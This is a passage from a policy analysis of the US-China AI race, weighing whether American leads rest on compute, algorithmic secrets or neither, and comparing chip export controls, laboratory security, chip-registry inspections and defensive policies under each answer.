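Parrack, the most optimistic, argues that the real American advantage is a 9-to-1 lead in compute, which a pause would leave intact. American companies could use twice as much compute for research as their Chinese counterparts and put the rest into safety and security. A laboratory with 3.5 times its counterpart's compute would have over 40% of its chips left for that work. A pause would also give companies time to guard their methods and weights, which he says China could otherwise take "overnight". But if secrets matter as much as Aschenbrenner thinks, companies should tighten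 their security before they slow down, because a leak would do the most damage during the pause.

### How large a lead is enough

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump rejects slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". *China's AI runs on American chips* (80,000 Hours) quotes his former AI adviser David Sacks as saying that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts". Amodei wants the democracies' lead to be as large as possible so that there is room for a slower pace.

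Qian objects that nobody knows when the lead will be large enough. People in Washington told her that the United States should get further ahead and then slow down, but none had a clear answer when she asked how far. She thinks the fear of losing to China is partly psychological. Estimates keep putting Chinese models behind, yet people point to China's electricity, researchers or factories as signs that it is about to win. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't make up for China's lack of chips. As long as the fear lasts, "get ahead first" will be an effective argument against any slowdown.

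The race model unexpectedly supports her. It does specify a sufficient lead, because the leader can be completely safe once Δ equals e. But that lead grows with enmity, so a country that becomes more afraid of its rival needs a larger one. Efforts to widen the gap may also raise enmity on the other side. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China could restrict rare earths further, and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that this threat has made Washington cautious about tougher measures.

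Qian's objection would be somewhat weaker if advocates of pacing said how long a lead a pause requires. The lead has to cover the pause, the time to train the next model and the error in measuring the gap. A six-month pause, with three months of training and perhaps three of error, would require a lead of a year. The average measured gap is seven months, so by this estimate the United States could not yet pause for six months by itself, but it could pause for about one. The estimate is crude and ignores the compute advantage that Parrack relies on. But with a figure like this, officials would at least know when the goal of "get ahead first" had been met.

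### Why inspectors can count chips but not ideas

If both countries slowed down together, neither would have to use up its lead. Each would need proof that the other had slowed down, and that proof is much easier to get for chips than for methods.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency to run controls much like those that Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed from nuclear safeguards. Every advanced chip would have a unique number in a registry, and inspectors would check a random sample. The chip supply chain would make this easier, because many of its steps have only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods he uses for comparison has at least six manufacturers.

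Random checks are powerful because the size of the sample hardly depends on the number of chips. If a country has diverted a share f of its registered chips, the chance that k random checks find at least one missing is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a country has diverted 1% of its chips, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the country owns 100,000 chips or 10 million. Inspectors also need to know what the chips are being used for. Belfield describes a proposal to send mathematical puzzles to random chips. A chip that doesn't return an answer in time may be in use for an undeclared training run, and inspectors learn nothing else about what it is computing.

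The weak point is that sampling can't find chips that never entered the registry, such as smuggled ones, so inspectors would have to look for hidden data centres instead. Belfield also admits that his scheme would be much less compelling if methods improved greatly or if companies learned to train one model across many small sites.

Inspectors can't check methods the way they can check chips, and a registry of ideas would reveal whatever it listed. A government can show that its chips are idle, but not that its researchers have stopped thinking about how to use them. A treaty that froze both countries' compute would therefore stop only part of the growth in effective compute. If efficiency kept growing 3-fold a year, effective compute would still grow at about 40% of its usual rate on a logarithmic scale. The freeze would also slow some efficiency research, since experiments need chips.

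Amodei proposes that companies embed outside evaluators, with access like an employee's, to check that the companies keep their safety commitments. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators could see whether a laboratory is running forbidden experiments, which counting chips would not reveal. Anthropic has committed to this on its own, and the arrangement can work where a company trusts the evaluators with its secrets.

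Verification is much harder between rival countries. An evaluator that Beijing trusted would have to see enough of an American laboratory's research to know what the laboratory was doing, and could then take its methods back to China. A country that believes its lead rests on secrets would probably refuse, but one that believes its lead rests on chips could let inspectors count them and lose very little, because knowing how many chips a rival has doesn't help anyone build more.

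## What goes wrong when policy assumes the wrong answer

Governments have had to decide what to protect before anyone could show what American AI leads depend on. Ben Buchanan's 2020 paper for Georgetown's CSET, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, described data, algorithms and computing power as the ingredients of AI. Buchanan then joined the Biden White House, which restricted chip exports in October 2022. In a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he says the central role of compute was one of several ideas he believed in 2021 but "couldn't prove to anyone". He thinks events have since proved him right, but the evidence from 2026 is still consistent with more than one explanation of the leads.

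### The cost of each wrong guess

The example from the first section shows how many months of lead each mistake could lose. A 10-fold advantage in chips gives the leader about 10 months, and a 4-fold advantage in methods gives it about 6. Suppose a government protects only what it believes the lead rests on, and the leader loses everything left unprotected. The table also shows the reverse case, in which the leader has 4 times the chips and 10 times the efficiency. In the last column, followers catch up in four months regardless of what anyone protects. That is about how far the best open-weight models have trailed on average since January 2026.

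| What policy assumes | If chips give 10 months and secrets 6 | If chips give 6 months and secrets 10 | If no lead lasts beyond 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: guards chips, lets methods leak | Loses 6 months of lead | Loses 10 months of lead | Defences arrive 12 months late |
| Secrets: guards laboratories, sells chips | Loses 10 months of lead | Loses 6 months of lead | Defences arrive 12 months late |
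| Nothing lasts: drops both controls, builds defences | Loses 16 months of lead | Loses 16 months of lead | Loses nothing |

A government that correctly guesses whether chips or secrets contribute more to the lead still loses 6 months of it, because the smaller share is left unprotected. A wrong guess loses only 4 months more, so in this example protecting both shares matters more than finding out which is larger. Guessing correctly matters much more if the shares are very unequal. If the leader had 30 times the chips and 1.33 times the efficiency, the lead would still be 16 months, but a right guess would lose about 1 month and a wrong one about 15.

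All these losses are upper limits, and how close a real mistake comes to them depends on how it works.

### Guarding chips while laboratories leak

A leaked method lets the follower do more with the chips it already has. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If they learned methods four times as efficient as their own, those chips would do the work of about 11 million. Smugglers would have to bring in more than 8 million chips to have the same effect, roughly 13 times Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled by the end of 2025.

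Governments are prone to this mistake because their existing tools suit chips. As Gupta and Reddie point out, agencies write export controls as thresholds, enforce them by licensing shipments and check them by auditing infrastructure. None of these methods works on a training recipe. In MIRI's research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call compute and security the main levers over AI development, and think security for algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than security for weights.

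Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks the leak has already happened. In October 2026 he said he was 90% sure that China had spies in both companies and could take their advances at any time. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports nothing to support the figure, and Paul Triolo, a consultant who studies Chinese technology, called the statement irresponsible, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*. The companies seem to take the threat seriously, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). If Coxon is right, the seven-month lead that outsiders measure is what remains after the theft, and better security would lengthen it.

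### Selling chips while guarding laboratories

Assuming that a lead comes from secrets when it comes from scale can lead a government to sell its rival the chips that rival finds hardest to get. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Unlimited sales of Nvidia's H200 would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and how far American companies can use the faster, less precise arithmetic that newer chips allow. The institute expects the sales to add to China's supply instead of replacing Chinese chips, because Huawei can't make enough to meet demand. Chinese laboratories could then build training clusters as powerful as American ones at about 50% higher cost.

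These ratios describe one year's production, and a country's whole stock of chips changes more slowly. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, considers a sale of three million H200s, which it estimates would exceed what China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same processor as an H100, so the sale would roughly double the compute that ChinaTalk counts and shorten the lead by about 3 months. To erase the full 10 months in the example, the follower would have to buy nine times as many chips as it already has. The number of chips sold therefore matters more than the decision to sell. The Carnegie Endowment argued this when Washington approved H200 sales, warning that millions of chips could upend the race while small, gradual sales would have far less effect.

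In *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), ITIF doubts that withholding chips hurts Beijing at all. Beijing restricted purchases of the H20 even after Washington had allowed its sale again, and ITIF concludes that the American ban had been doing what China wanted by protecting its domestic chipmakers. But Chinese opinion is divided. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a camp that wants to buy the most advanced chips so that Chinese AI doesn't fall further behind. Chinese companies also seem to want American chips, since they have reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*.

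A government that puts protecting secrets first may also drive away the people who discover them, more than a third of whom are of Chinese origin. In a CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers, published in 2023, more named talent than compute as important to a project's success. If losing foreign staff slowed the leader's progress in methods by a fifth, the lead would shrink by about a month every year, and some who left would take their knowledge to competitors. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* singles out driving away Chinese researchers as a way the Trump administration could squander the lead. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that laboratories can keep recruiting abroad if they vet people according to risk.

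### Misjudging how long a lead lasts

Officials who expect a long lead have little reason to hurry with defence. Suppose the leader's model can find a new class of software flaw, and a government gives hospitals and power companies 16 months to fix their systems. If an open-weight model can find the same flaws after four months, attackers have a year to exploit them.

A lead in hacking capability could disappear quickly. Zhipu said that its open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, released only months earlier. Noahpinion notes that nobody had independently verified the results and that Mythos was still comfortably ahead on other measures. Defence plans still have to allow for the claim being true, because waiting for confirmation uses up the time defenders need to prepare.

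The opposite error is to abandon controls because a rival has produced one impressive model, as critics urged after DeepSeek's R1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that chip controls do more to limit a country's whole AI industry than to stop a single training run. A country short of chips can still train one flagship model, but it would struggle to train many or serve them widely. A better sign that controls had failed would be Chinese companies serving as many users and running as many experiments as American ones.

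The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) argues that the AI race has no finish line, and that a country gains more from using new technology throughout its economy than from inventing it first. Chan's *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) describes Chinese policy in similar terms, with more emphasis on efficiency, adoption and robots than on AGI. If they are right, the 16 lost months in the bottom row of the table matter less than they seem to. This argument is more convincing for factories and offices than for hacking, where an attacker can use a better model as soon as it exists.

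### Which errors can be undone

Nobody can recall chips once they are sold, but their effect on the lead shrinks over time. IFP finds that recent generations of chips have stayed in use for training frontier models for about four years. If China's other supplies doubled its stock every year, the three million H200s that initially cut the lead by 3 months would cut it by only about 1 month after two years. By then, however, their owners would have used them to train models and earn money.

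Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer, argues in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* that American companies should lease compute to Chinese customers instead of selling them chips, because the owner can cut off access in a crisis. The November 2026 rule restricts such leasing in foreign data centres but leaves it possible inside the United States.

A leaked method also loses its value as better ones replace it. If a laboratory's efficiency grew 3-fold a year, it could rebuild a 4-fold advantage within 15 months of a complete leak, provided it kept every new method to itself and the follower found nothing on its own. When a model's weights are published, better models make it less useful to businesses over time, but it can still help with the same attacks as on the day of its release, and only better defences reduce that danger.

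Rules can be rewritten, though not always quickly. According to The National Law Review, the Commerce Department took eighteen months to replace the AI Diffusion Rule after dropping it. The department can't take back the models that Chinese companies trained on rented chips in the meantime. A ban on foreign researchers is even harder to undo, because lifting it doesn't bring back people who have found jobs and moved their families elsewhere.

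These differences favour keeping controls while the evidence is unsettled, because a government can allow chip sales later but can't reverse sales already made. Belfield adds that states controlling the chip supply chain can later use that power for other purposes. They could, for example, deny chips to a country that offered itself as an unregulated "compute haven".

Keeping the controls also pushes China to rely on its own chips, which is hard to reverse. According to Chan, Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, and Chinese chips had almost 41% by 2025. Some of that shift reflects sales that Washington blocked. But lifting the controls would not persuade Beijing to depend on American suppliers again, so waiting for better evidence also has a downside.

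### When one control backs up the other

Chips and secrets are not fully separate, because a follower needs chips to use a stolen method. If effective compute is physical compute times algorithmic efficiency (E = C × A), a 4-fold gain in efficiency is worth about 6 months to a developer of any size. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, and the same may be true of other methods.

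Suppose that a leaked method gives a 4-fold gain to a company with as many chips as the leader, but only a 2-fold gain to a follower with a tenth as many. A leak alone then shortens the leader's lead by about 3 months, instead of the 6 months it would if the follower had as many chips. Selling the follower enough chips to match the leader shortens the lead by 10 months if the laboratories stay secure. If both happen, the lead shrinks by 16 months, 3 more than the two separate losses combined. Chip controls would therefore also protect part of the value of the secrets.

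In this example, chip controls add 10 months to the lead while the secrets are safe and 13 months after they have leaked. A government that has failed to protect its secrets therefore has more reason to restrict chips, contrary to the common argument that expected leaks make the controls pointless.

The theft of weights is an exception, because chip controls then limit only how many copies the thief can run.

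### Where the controls compete

Money is the smallest problem. The hardware seized in one smuggling case is typically worth more than the BIS's yearly enforcement budget, according to City Journal, and the Trump administration asked for a 77% increase in the bureau's overall budget. Companies pay for most of their own security, and only the strictest security, with isolated sites and government clearances, would need much public money.

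Political effort is limited, and the four recent bills reviewed in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* all concern chips, chipmaking machines or rented compute. Musser, who led the CSET survey, suggests that policy on people gets less attention because governments can fairly easily buy chips or keep others from buying them, while measures to help companies and universities find talent are politically charged or slow to work.

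Chip controls compete with other policies most for allied goodwill, because they need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies give up sales. Chatham House says Washington's policy changes have made it hard for these countries to plan their industries. Selling H200s to China after asking allies to hold back makes this worse, and the Carnegie Endowment lists alienating allies among the risks. Chung objects to bargaining with controls at all, and thinks such deals weaken allies' reasons to cooperate. In one deal, Washington suspended for a year its plan to extend the Entity List to listed companies' affiliates, and China suspended its controls on rare earths.

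Nationality rules for laboratory staff reduce allies' goodwill, as the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did when it cut off businesses in allied countries. A government that wants Dutch help with chipmaking machines has a reason not to treat Dutch engineers as security risks.

Some would still pursue every approach at once. The America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* proposes securing the supply chain against theft, tightening controls on chips, cloud computing and chipmaking machines, preparing for AI-enabled threats, and developing ways to disable dangerous foreign projects. That last step could greatly increase the enmity that makes races more dangerous. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues that controls meant for a few critical technologies have already spread to much of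 the chip and computing industry. Chan would keep controls selective and put most of the effort into fixing American weaknesses, such as slow grid connections for data centres, few strong open-weight models and too little compute for university researchers.

### Policies that hold under every answer

Few analysts have compared strategies systematically. Barnett and Scher come closest, rating four strategies on the risks of losing control of AI, misuse, war and authoritarian lock-in. They rate every risk as high for an American national project to win the race, except misuse. For an international halt, they rate every risk as low except lock-in, which they rate as medium. These ratings are their own judgements and favour the halt that MIRI advocates. Barnett and Scher compare ways of organising AI development and leave the importance of algorithmic secrets as an open research question.

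The table below asks how each policy would do under the three answers about leads.

| Policy | If leads rest on compute | If leads rest on secrets | If no lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate security for weights and methods | Stops thefts that bypass chip controls | Protects the main advantage | Gives defenders somewhat longer |
| Fixing software flaws, screening DNA orders | Protects against models that spread later | The same, and sooner after a leak | The main protection |
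| Testing new models, including foreign open ones | Checks whether controls work | Can reveal a sudden jump in capability | Tells defenders what is coming |
| Tight chip controls | Protect the main advantage | Limit what a leak is worth | Buy a few months at most |
| Clearances and isolated research sites | Slow research for a small gain | May be worth the delay | Mostly wasted |
| Unlimited chip sales | The most costly mistake | Still loses part of the lead | Cost little |

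The first three policies help in every case, and moderate security has the strongest claim because stolen weights erase a lead from any source. Woodward and Rogoyski argue for "resilience-first" on similar grounds, as the approach most likely to work across a wide range of possible AI capabilities. They also respond to critics who think countries needn't worry about depending on American AI because controls on access to models are futile. They reply that this futility is a reason to doubt the controls, but it doesn't reduce the dependence.

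Tight chip controls depend less on the answer than clearances do, because they keep some value even if secrets matter more. AI Frontiers proposes a compromise that would tie the quality of exported chips to what China can make itself, keeping the American advantage in compute at a fixed, favourable level. Holding it at 5-fold would give a lead of about 7 months from chips, 3 fewer than in the example, while preserving some sales and influence. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports the fear that such conditional sales would finance the Chinese technology meant to replace American products. The compromise would also require Washington to know how much compute China has, but estimates range from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. If American compute is held at 14 million, China's disadvantage could be anywhere from about 3-fold to 8-fold, which the formula turns into a lead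 of 5 to 9 months.
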